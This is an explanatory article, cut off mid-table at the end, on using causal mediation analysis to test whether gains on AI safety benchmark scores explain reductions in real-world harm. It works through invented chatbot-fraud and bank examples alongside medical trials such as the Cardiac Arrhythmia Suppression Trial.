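# Testing whether better scores on safety evaluations account for reduced real-world harm: causal mediation analysis

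## What the question is, and why a better score and less harm do not settle it

Causal mediation analysis is a group of statistical methods for finding out how an intervention produces its effect. They divide the effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and a part that reaches the outcome in other ways. In an old example from farming, soil fumigants raise oat yields and also reduce the number of eelworms, which attack the crop. The question is whether yields rise because there are fewer eelworms or because of something else the fumigant does. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, take the example from a 1957 paper by the statistician Cochran and date the formal study of the problem to 1992. Epidemiologists, psychologists and political scientists now use these methods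 routinely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used mediation analysis to study why teams of AI agents often do worse on safety goals than a single agent running the same model.

AI developers face a version of the fumigant question. The harm a released system does is hard to observe, so developers choose a test score (an evaluation metric) to stand in for it and judge safety work by whether the score improves. In medicine, such a stand-in is called a surrogate. Even if the score improves and harm then falls, the safety work may not have reduced harm by improving whatever the test measures.

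### One update, four explanations

In an invented example, a developer trains its chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud. The pass rate is the share of 1,000 fraudulent test requests that the chatbot declines, as judged by an AI grader. It rises from 82 percent for the old version to 94 percent for the new one. Fraud reports fall from 40 per 100,000 conversations in the month before the new version's release to 30 in the month after.

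Any of the following could lie behind those figures:

- The update works through what the test measures. The chatbot declines more fraudulent requests in real use, as it does on the test, and fraudsters who get no help defraud fewer people.
- The update works by another route. Say the same training also led the chatbot to add a scam warning whenever a conversation turns to money transfers. Would-be victims read the warnings and keep their money, while fraudsters reword their requests and get as much help as before.
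- Something else changed at the same time. The developer's security team closed several thousand stolen accounts that month, or the reporting form moved to a page that fewer people find.
- The score moved and the behaviour did not. The training data may have contained requests very like the ones on the test, or the grader may be kinder to the new version's wording.

Even a small difference in an AI grader's accuracy between two versions can shift their scores. Schultzberg (2026) gives a formula for this shift in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. By that formula, if 65 percent of the new version's replies deserve a pass, a grader that is three percentage points better at recognising good replies from the new version than from the old one adds about two points to the new version's score, even if the quality of the replies hasn't changed. Testing on more requests makes the score more precise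 but doesn't remove this error.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. If the score rose without a change in the model's behaviour, one of the other explanations must also be true, because a higher score alone would not reduce fraud. The developer's next step depends on which combination is true. If the refusals reduced fraud, an update that raises the pass rate from 94 to 98 percent is a reasonable bet. If the warnings reduced it, the developer could remove them from the next version as clutter, see no change in the pass rate, and discover the mistake only when reported fraud rises.

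### Potential outcomes and the total effect

Before asking how the update reduced harm, we need to define what it means for the update to reduce harm. The usual way is through potential outcomes, an idea that *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces to Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials and to Rubin, who popularised it in the 1970s. Each unit (here, a conversation) has two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is the harm that would follow if the conversation ran on the updated chatbot, and *Y*(0) is the harm if it ran on the old one. The effect of the update on that conversation is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe this effect, however much data they collect, because the same conversation can run on only one version. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

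Averages are easier to work with. The total effect is the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over all conversations of interest, which equals the average of *Y*(1) minus the average of *Y*(0). A negative total effect means the update reduces harm.

An intervention can harm some people even when its average effect is zero or beneficial. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which twenty members of Zeus's family might receive heart transplants. Ten would die if all received transplants, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Fraud could likewise fall modestly overall even though the update made some conversations worse.

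The definition also requires two conditions that a deployed chatbot can easily violate. First, one unit's outcome must not depend on which version other units get. A fraudster refused by the new version may start another conversation and get the old version, in which case the harm from the second conversation depends on what happened in the first. Second, "the update" must be a single intervention. If business customers add their own instructions that switch off half of it, "the update" refers to several interventions with different effects.

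In the invented case, the drop from 40 reports to 30 is not the total effect, because it compares the new version this month with the old version last month, and the months differ in other ways, such as the number of stolen accounts in circulation. This is confounding, which means that something other than the intervention makes the groups' outcomes differ. The source is usually a common cause, a factor that influences both who gets the intervention and what their outcomes are. Here the common cause is the month, which determines the version in use and also affects the number of reports.

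Randomising removes this problem. Suppose the developer runs both versions for a month and assigns each new conversation to one of them by a coin flip. The flip is unrelated to the user's purpose or the closed accounts, so the two groups, or arms, have the same potential outcomes on average. Reports in the old arm then estimate the average of *Y*(0), and reports in the new arm estimate the average of *Y*(1). If the old arm produces 36 reports per 100,000 conversations and the new arm 30, the total effect is a fall of 6, and the other 4 would have disappeared without the new version. With a million conversations in each arm, those rates amount to 360 and 300 reports. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty if the reports are independent of each other.

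### What randomising the update leaves open

So the update reduces fraud. Whether it does so through refusals is a separate matter, and a causal diagram makes the difficulty easier to see. In such a diagram an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the former can change the latter. The simplest one for this problem has two routes:

intervention → metric → harm

intervention → harm

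The lower arrow stands for every route that bypasses the metric, including scam warnings. The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that follows the upper route, and the direct effect is the rest. "Metric" is shorthand for the behaviour that the score is meant to measure, because the behaviour could prevent harm but the score itself cannot. We assume for now that the score measures this behaviour accurately, and that the developer grades live conversations by the same rule as the test, so that each conversation has a score.

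The coin flip determines only which version a conversation gets. Within either arm, scores still differ because users and requests differ. For example, an experienced fraudster splits a request into innocent-looking pieces, which lowers the conversation's score, and is also better at robbing people. Experience is then a common cause of the score and the harm, so low scores will be associated with high harm even if refusals protect no one.

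Khamseh draws the same causal structure for hiring in the lecture slides *Methods for Causal Inference*. An applicant's gender can affect the hiring decision directly or through qualifications, and income affects both qualifications and hiring. Gender and income therefore each create a back-door path, a chain of arrows that links qualifications to hiring without using the arrow between them. The chatbot update creates such a path between score and fraud. Because the update can change both, they may move together across the arms even when neither influences the other.

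If harm differs between the old and new versions among conversations with the same score, that difference need not be the part of the update's effect that bypasses the metric. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a small counterexample, recast here in terms of safety. Let *T* be 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and let *U* be how benign the user's purpose is, which nobody records. The score is *M* = *T* + *U*, and harm is *Y* = 10 − *M* − *U*. By construction, the update lowers harm by 1, entirely through the score.

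If two conversations both score 3, the one on the new version must have *U* = 2, so its harm is 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. The one on the old version must have *U* = 3, so its harm is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. At equal scores, the new version looks worse by 1. An analyst who trusted that comparison would conclude that the update lowers harm by 2 through the score and raises it by 1 in some other way. Those two effects add up to the correct total, a reduction of 1, but both are wrong. Holding the score fixed compares less benign users of the new version with more benign users of the old one, which undoes the randomisation.

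Real trials have the same problem. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers randomly showed students one of two news reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally, to see whether the framing changed tolerance for the Klan by changing attitudes to free speech and public order. The researchers could randomise the reports but not the attitudes, and a student's political ideology may well affect both attitudes and tolerance. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* (Lee, Herbert and colleagues, 2019) analyses a trial of hand exercises for people with rheumatoid arthritis. The exercises improved hand function by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the analysis attributed 1.1 of those points to stronger grip. A moderately strong unmeasured common cause of grip and function would be enough to reduce the 1.1-point estimate to zero. The 4.4-point estimate doesn't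 have this weakness because the exercises were randomly assigned.

### Correlation, mediation and prediction

People who call a safety metric "valid" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

A metric correlates with harm when conversations or models with worse scores have more harm. Common causes can produce this correlation even if the metric has no effect on harm. Much of the routine checking of evaluations is of this general kind. As Schultzberg observes, these checks test whether an automated grader agrees with human labels on individual outputs, or whether a benchmark ranks different models as people would. Neither check measures the effect of changing a system.

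A stronger claim is that the metric mediates the effect of a particular intervention. Here, that means the update lowered harm by changing what the metric measures. This claim needs evidence about the steps between the update and the harm, which a randomised release doesn't supply by itself.

Another claim is that changes in the metric predict changes in harm: across a series of updates, those that raise the score most also lower harm most. A developer who wants to release updates based on the score, without measuring harm each time, relies on this claim. Testing it requires a record of past updates with their effects on both the score and harm measured.

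Schultzberg proves that mediation is neither sufficient nor necessary for prediction. Two invented updates to a chatbot show why it isn't sufficient. Each raises the fraud test's pass rate by ten points and affects fraud only through refusals. One makes the chatbot refuse fraudsters, and fraud falls. The other makes it refuse anybody who mentions a bank transfer, including people asking whether a message they have received is a scam, and fraud rises. Refusals mediate the whole effect, but we can't tell from the ten-point gain whether fraud will rise or fall. Prediction without mediation is possible when some deeper change in the model shifts both the score and the harm, in the same proportion with every update. The score then forecasts harm very well, although none of the effect passes through it.

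### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known example of a real correlation leading to a failed prediction comes from cardiology. By the 1980s a large body of research had shown that heart-attack survivors with many extra, out-of-rhythm beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed those beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs should prevent sudden deaths and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, as Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Many thought it would be unethical to run a trial in which some patients went without the drugs.

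In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, investigators first gave each patient one of three drugs and checked that the extra heartbeats subsided. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), this happened in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those 1,727 were randomly assigned to active drug or placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the improvement doctors hoped for in the metric. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7 percent), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

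According to Journal Watch's (1991) summary of the final analysis, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of all the deaths, but deaths from other heart causes were also more common on the drugs (17 against 5).

The trial settled the total effect of these two drugs, but not whether suppressing the extra beats mediated any of it. Suppression may have done nothing for anyone, or it may have saved some patients while the drugs killed a larger number in another way. The death counts show only the net effect. The result also does not automatically apply to other patients. The preliminary report left that question open, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later stretched the finding well beyond heart-attack survivors, to heart conditions on which the trial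 had no data. Other surrogates have been more reliable. Lauer notes that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also reduce the risk of stroke, heart attack or early death.

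## Defining the intervention, the metric, the harm and the unit they are measured on

Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recorded the treatment, the metric and the outcome for each patient. AI developers seldom have such records. A safety update often bundles several changes, much of the harm goes unseen, and a benchmark score describes a model, while harm happens to a person. Developers have to decide how to handle these problems before they calculate anything, and their choices limit what they can conclude from the result.

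### The intervention and what it is compared with

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a typical bundle of changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the new model complied with OpenAI's standard 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. That test covers only the model's replies, so a break reminder might prevent harm without changing the score.

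Studying the training, hotlines and break reminders as a bundle is fine if the question is whether to release them together. In a mediation analysis, though, the benefit of the break reminders would be part of the direct effect, along with every other effect that bypasses the score. To isolate the effect of the training, a developer should give both arms the hotlines and reminders and vary only the training.

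The comparison arm needs to be defined as carefully as the intervention. OpenAI reported that undesired replies to difficult mental-health conversations in live traffic fell by 65 percent relative to the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025. Clinicians who rated replies to such conversations found 39 percent fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Because the two percentages describe different changes, they cannot be combined to show how much of one improvement the other explains.

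For misuse, it also matters what people could do without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. It defines the harmful capability uplift ratio as the success rate of people with AI divided by that of people without it. In an invented trial with 100 participants in each arm, 10 complete a mock fraud using a search engine, 30 using the old chatbot and 15 using the new one. The update halves the success rate and lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.5, but the new chatbot still makes fraud easier than it would be without a chatbot. A mediation analysis of the update must compare the new chatbot with the old one, while comparing it with the search engine shows how much uplift remains.

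### Ways of measuring harm

Counted incidents, such as the fraud reports in the invented example, come closest to measuring the harm, but they miss what victims don't notice or report. The intervention can also change how much people report. If the new version's scam warnings help people realise that someone has already defrauded them, reports may rise while fraud falls. Fraud victims also usually don't know which chatbot conversation helped the fraudster, so a developer may know how many incidents occurred in a month but be unable to link any of them to a conversation.

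Developers can instead follow up with users and ask how they are doing. This captures effects that transcripts don't contain, but it is slow and people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the chatbot service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them (37 percent) again about a year later. The analysis corrected statistically for dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people leave. If an intervention changes who comes back, even a randomised comparison of the people who remain can mislead. Shorter trials lose fewer people but have other problems. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot in which participants completed weekly questionnaires on emotional wellbeing. Early exits were balanced across the groups, but the chatbot temporarily lost access to participants' meal data, and the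 researchers had to retrain one of its models.

Developers mostly have graded output, which means that a person or an AI grader reads a sample of live replies and marks the bad ones. Grades arrive quickly, and each belongs to a known conversation, but the conversations that matter are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught every such message but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would flag about 100 harmless messages for each real one. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

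Even a perfectly graded bad reply is only a proxy for harm, because the harm depends on who reads it and acts on it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had an AI judge rate health and financial advice from three leading models on a seven-point safety scale, with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same replies fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the description. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the users were hypothetical and the researchers hadn't formally validated the judge against human ratings. But a grader who sees only the transcript will often lack the information needed to tell whether a reply is dangerous.

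How often people encounter bad replies also matters. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve exposure to harm. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests of a given kind that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of self-harm requests and 4.9 percent of hate and toxicity requests. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in real use, so the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about six times as high for hate and toxicity as for self-harm. This weighting makes a score more representative of real use, but it still counts replies rather than injuries.

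A grader's agreement with experts does not establish that its scores track real-world outcomes. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on rubrics that trained experts had already applied to the same lessons. They compared both sets of ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not track learning gains better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively associated with those gains. Some of the mismatch may come from the difference in units, since the ratings covered a segment of one lesson and the gains covered a teacher's whole year.

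### When no unit carries both the score and the harm

AI developers face a worse form of the same mismatch. A benchmark score is measured for a whole model, while harm is measured for a conversation or a user. In the invented trial of the fraud update, all million conversations on the old version have the same benchmark pass rate, 82 percent, and all million on the new version have 94 percent. The score therefore indicates only which version a conversation ran on.

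A similar problem arises in trials that assign whole clinics, rather than patients, to a treatment. *Semiparametric Bayesian inference for causal mediation in cluster randomized trials* (Bae, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) covers the case in which the mediator describes the clinic and the outcome belongs to the patient. One of its conditions, positivity, requires every relevant value of the mediator to have some chance of occurring in each arm. Two chatbot versions with one score each violate this condition completely. To work out how much of the fall in fraud came through the score, an analyst must estimate how much fraud the new version would allow if its pass rate were still 82 percent. No conversation in either arm provides evidence about that, and collecting more would not help.

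There are three common ways round this, and they answer different questions.

**Score live conversations.** This is what the fraud example has assumed so far, and it puts version, score and harm on the same unit. The method has costs:

- The mediator is now the chatbot's behaviour in real use. If live refusals turn out to explain the fall in fraud, it remains open whether the pass rate on the 1,000 test requests tracks live refusals.
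- Most conversations contain no fraudulent request and so have no score. Keeping only those that do can undo the randomisation. If fraudsters learn that the new version refuses them and stop asking, the requests left in the new arm come from a different mix of people.
- Harm has to come from another source. If the developer also defines harm as a bad grade on the same rubric, the metric explains all of the effect by construction.

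A conversation may also be too small a unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become clear only across several conversations, because a later request looks harmless without the earlier one. OpenAI responded with "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to the next. When these notes are used, what happens in one conversation depends on which version handled the previous one, so users are a better unit of assignment and analysis than conversations.

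Users also affect each other. For example, a fraudster who gets a working script can pass it on. For trials with this kind of spillover, *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026) describes a way to divide the indirect effect into a part that runs through a person's own mediator and a part that runs through the mediators of others in the same group. A developer could use this method only if it knew which users belong to the same group.

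**Runs as the unit of analysis.** A run is a single attempt by an AI system at a staged task. Runs suit mediation analysis well because the experimenter can repeat them thousands of times, assign the versions at random and log both the metric and the outcome. The data support conclusions about harm inside the staged task. Extending those conclusions to deployment requires a separate argument that real users would behave like the staged ones, even when the developer simulates deployment by making the tasks resemble real traffic.

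**A developer can treat each release as one data point**, pairing its unchanged benchmark score with the rate of harm under that release. The developer can then ask whether releases with better scores have less harm, but can't draw conclusions about individuals, because fraud could be lower under high-scoring releases even if the people those releases refuse to help still commit it. There are also very few data points. Bae and colleagues apply their method to a trial in Kenya with 24 health facilities spread over four arms, and they examine one mediator at a time because so few facilities can't support a model with several. Few developers have 24 comparable releases with harm measured the same way throughout, and nobody assigned those releases at random.

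### What an unreliable score does to the analysis

Treating releases as data points makes sense only if a model's score is a fairly stable property of the model. Gringras (2026) tested this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using six leading models of early 2026, four safety benchmarks and four deployment configurations. In one configuration the model answered directly. The other three used scaffolds, which are software that organises a model's work. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, another added a second copy of the model as a critic, and the third ("map-reduce") split each question into sub-questions and combined the answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refuses the right requests. The main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

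On average, the tool-using and critic scaffolds changed measured safety by less than one percentage point, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The effect varied greatly by model. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. In a separate experiment, changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended, and the scoring method to match, shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks.

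Gringras then estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, using the generalizability coefficient. *AI Cartography* (2026) defines this as the "true" variance divided by the expected observed variance, where the true variance reflects differences between models that persist across benchmarks and scaffolds. A value of 1 would mean that the combined score ranks models perfectly, and 0 that it carries no information about them. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. It is based on five models because a sixth lacked usable sycophancy data. A method that can include all six gives 0.37, with an interval from 0 to 0.89. Both intervals are too wide to show whether the combined score is worthless or quite good.

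If measurement errors are random, low reliability shrinks the estimated indirect effect towards zero. Let *a* be the update's average effect on the behaviour of interest, and let *b* be the change in harm for each unit of that behaviour. In a simple linear model, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. If a noisy score is used in place of the behaviour, the estimate of *a* is still correct on average, but the noise weakens the relation between score and harm. The estimate of *b* therefore shrinks to *r* × *b*, where *r* is the score's reliability among units in the same arm, and the estimated indirect effect becomes *r* × *a* × *b*. The total effect is unchanged, so the rest of the indirect effect is counted as direct.

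Suppose better refusals caused the entire drop of 6 fraud reports per 100,000 conversations in the invented trial. With a reliability of 0.879, the analysis would attribute 5.3 of the 6 to the score. With 0.251 it would attribute 1.5, and with 0 it would attribute none. At low reliability, a developer might discard a good metric because it appears to explain little. Collecting more conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

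Gringras's coefficient concerns the ranking of models by their average over four benchmarks, so a developer who scores individual conversations needs a separate estimate for those scores. Error can also be systematic. If the developer changes the question format between versions, the grader treats the versions differently, or only the new version recognises that it is being tested, the whole arm's score shifts. The estimate of *a* is then also wrong, and the indirect effect can be overestimated.

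### A medical trial and the gap between test and use

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues on language models as medical assistants, and try to break down the gap it measured between benchmark performance and real use. Given complete case descriptions written by doctors, the models identified the right condition 95 percent of the time. When users consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34 percent, no better than for participants without a model.

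Raman and colleagues get from one figure to the other by dropping the benchmark's assumptions in turn:

| Setting | Right condition | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written description, single prompt | 95% | |
| Patient-written description, single prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient-written description, several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| Real users in the trial | 34% | 30 points |

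They attribute the first 31 points to "task assumptions", which a researcher can test with conversation data alone. A benchmark that used patients' own words and several turns of conversation would address these. They attribute the other 30 points to "outcome assumptions" about what people do with the answers, such as the assumption that the user will accept the model's conclusion. No benchmark can test outcome assumptions without data on people.

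Raman and colleagues note that the order of the two task steps doesn't affect their 31-point total, though it may change the division into 12 and 19. But the split between 31 and 30 depends on taking both task steps before the outcome step. If users who gave the model a doctor's description and got a single reply had named the right condition 50 percent of the time, starting with the outcome step would assign 45 points to the outcome assumptions and leave 16 for the task. The published steps don't include this measurement. Raman and colleagues call the split an approximation, meant to show which assumptions deserve testing.

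Only the test conditions changed. Nobody modified the models to make them safer or better, so there was no intervention whose effect could pass through the benchmark. The split is therefore not a mediation analysis, and it does not show that half the effect went through the benchmark. The 30 points are what was left over, and they include any other difference between the trial and the earlier steps. The split also does not show what would happen if a developer improved the model. A rise from 95 to 98 percent on the benchmark might add three points in real use or none.

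### Whether tests of a model can establish safety in deployment

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write the behaviour of a deployed system as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is everything the developer builds around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including who uses it and who supervises. In their hypothetical example, users at two hospitals ask the same model about a drug interaction. One hospital's system passes on the model's first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone gives both systems the same score, even though they differ in safety.

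The logic is hard to dispute, but the evidence on how much it matters in practice is mixed. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions to help users check their answers. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. But two of Gringras's three scaffolds barely changed average safety scores. A test of the bare model may therefore be a fair guide for some systems, but a developer can't know which without testing the whole system.

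Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that operational measures such as clicks, speed, retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company's goals, but not whether users can check what it tells them or who has to notice and repair its mistakes. They are answering the objection that companies already watch live traffic and run randomised comparisons of versions, and so don't need benchmarks to tell them about deployment. They add that collecting operational data doesn't validate the claims that companies make from benchmark scores. They do accept a stronger form of the objection, that the field should standardise what practitioners already do.

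The reply works against clicks and retention, but it has less force against the monitoring OpenAI describes, in which the company grades live responses for safety. Those grades may still not track what happens to people, and neither side of the dispute has data on whether they do.

Even the modest version of the argument has a practical consequence for mediation analysis. Suppose a developer leaves the model unchanged and puts a filter in front of it that blocks fraudulent requests. The bare model's pass rate stays at 82 percent, so that score can't mediate any of the fall in fraud, and the whole benefit would appear as a direct effect. If the developer runs the same 1,000 requests through the filter and the model together, the pass rate can rise, and the developer can then test whether the rise accounts for any of the fall in fraud.

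## Splitting the fall in harm into a part through the metric and a part outside it

Most of the theory of causal mediation concerns a situation that never occurs, in which people use the new system but the metric keeps the value it would have had under the old system. Analysts have to define that situation exactly and work out what must be true for them to learn about it from real data.

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for customers who are unsure about a payment. Here the people who might lose money are the ones in the conversations, unlike in the example of the chatbot that refuses fraudsters. (The bank and its numbers are invented.) A conversation passes the bank's rubric if the chatbot tells the customer to check who they are paying before they send money. The bank then releases an update that trains the chatbot to give this advice more often and adds a button under every reply that connects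 the customer to its fraud line. It randomly assigns customers to the old or new version, grades one conversation per customer, and counts a harm if the customer loses money to a scam within 30 days. Losses of any size count the same, so this measure would miss a change in their severity.

| | Without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that pass | 70% | 90% |
| Harm per 10,000 conversations that fail | 40 | 30 |
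| Harm per 10,000 conversations that pass | 10 | 8 |
| Harm per 10,000 conversations overall | 19.0 | 10.2 |

The last row is calculated from the others. On the old version, for instance, 30 percent of conversations fail and 70 percent pass, so harm is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19.0. The total effect of the update is 10.2 − 19.0 = −8.8.

### Controlled and natural effects

Let *T* be 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and let *M* be the grade, pass or fail. *Y*(*t*, *m*) is the harm that would follow if a conversation ran on version *t* and got grade *m*. E[ ] is the average over all conversations.

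The simplest way to shut off the route through the metric is to give every conversation the same grade. The result is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(*m*) = E[*Y*(1, *m*)] − E[*Y*(0, *m*)]

If nothing distorts the comparison within each grade, the controlled direct effect at the bank is 30 − 40 = −10 when every conversation fails and 8 − 10 = −2 when every conversation passes. The button therefore prevents much more harm among customers who got poor advice.

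The controlled direct effect is useful when something other than the intervention is about to hold the metric at a set value. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give the example of a campaign against childhood burns that works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. If a city is about to cap heater temperatures by law, the controlled direct effect at the cap is the reduction in burns that the campaign will still produce.

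The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart, because no variable can be held fixed to shut off the direct route. Subtracting it from the total effect doesn't produce one either. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, shows that the remainder, known as the portion eliminated, can be non-zero even if the treatment never changes the mediator. Suppose the update had changed nobody's advice, so the bank's pass rate stayed at 70 percent, and the harm rates were as in the table. The total effect would be −4.4 and the controlled direct effect among passes −2, leaving a portion eliminated of −2.4.

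Natural effects keep each conversation at the grade it would have had anyway. Let *M*(0) be a conversation's grade on the old version and *M*(1) its grade on the new one. Then:

Natural direct effect = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))]

Proportion mediated = natural indirect effect ÷ total effect

The direct effect is the change in harm when the version changes and the grade stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change in harm when the grade then changes under the new version. E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] is added in one and subtracted in the other, so it cancels and the two effects sum to the total effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined this direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure", and that Judea Pearl renamed it "natural" in 2001.

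The two kinds of direct effect can differ even for one person. Pearl (2013, the online copy of the 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*) imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when a drug gives them a headache, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because that effect is measured at the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is large. The natural direct effect is the relevant one if the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work once reformulated to stop causing headaches.

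### The mediation formula

Nobody at the bank has a conversation on the new version with the old version's grade, so no column of data contains *Y*(1, *M*(0)). Pearl showed that, under assumptions set out below, its average can be assembled from quantities that the bank does observe:

E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] = Σ E[*Y* | *T* = 1, *M* = *m*, *X* = *x*] × P(*M* = *m* | *T* = 0, *X* = *x*) × P(*X* = *x*)

The sum runs over every grade *m* and every value *x* of the customer characteristics recorded before the conversation. For each kind of customer, it weights the new version's harm rate at each grade by how often the old version received that grade, then averages over customers.

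With no recorded characteristics, the bank's figure is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6. The natural direct effect is 14.6 − 19.0 = −4.4 and the natural indirect effect is 10.2 − 14.6 = −4.4. Half of the fall in harm went through the advice, so the proportion mediated is 50 percent.

### Why the same data also give 68 percent

The calculation above changed the version first and the grades second, but the bank could also change the grades first. With the old version's harm rates and the new version's pass rate, harm would be 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.0.

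| Harm per 10,000 | Old version's harm rates | New version's harm rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's pass rate | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| New version's pass rate | 13.0 | 10.2 |

The fall from 19.0 to 10.2 can be split in two ways, both correct. Splitting it at 14.6 gives an indirect effect of −4.4. Splitting it at 13.0 gives an indirect effect of 13.0 − 19.0 = −6.0, or 68 percent of the total, and a direct effect of −2.8.

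The 68 percent and 50 percent figures differ because the update and the metric interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Without the button, good advice prevents 30 harms per 10,000 conversations (40 − 10). With the button, it prevents 22 (30 − 8), since some customers who get poor advice now ring the fraud line and keep their money. The update raised the pass rate by 20 percentage points, so the two indirect effects differ by 0.2 × (30 − 22) = 1.6 harms per 10,000 conversations. Either the advice or the button alone could have prevented these harms. They are attributed to the advice in the 68 percent figure and to the button in the 50 percent figure.

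Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator* (Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses data on 864 adolescents from a trial of a drug-prevention programme. The mediator is whether an adolescent intended to smoke, measured two months after the programme, and the outcome is whether they were smoking a month later. The programme cut smoking from 22.4 to 14.8 percent. When we apply the mediation formula to the published counts, weaker intentions account for 36 percent of that fall by the bank's first route and 39 percent by the other. The two figures are close because the interaction between the programme and intentions was small.

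Schuler and colleagues pass on a suggestion from Nguyen and others for cases where the choice of split matters. If the question is whether there is any mediated effect, the analyst should report the split that gives 50 percent here. If the analyst takes mediation for granted and asks whether the treatment also works in other ways, they should report the split that gives 68 percent. If neither question has priority, they should report both. A developer with a favourite metric has a reason to prefer the larger number, so it should choose the split before it sees the data.

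The intermediate figures also help with particular decisions, such as whether a bank should remove the button. If the button accounts for all of the effect outside the advice, removing it should raise harm from 10.2 to 13.0. The direct effect of −4.4 would overstate the increase, because it assumes the advice is still poor.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

The documentation for the statistics program SAS, SAS's *Causal Mediation Effects*, lists four assumptions, all of them about common causes.

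| What must be absent | What a violation would look like at the bank | Does assigning versions at random prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
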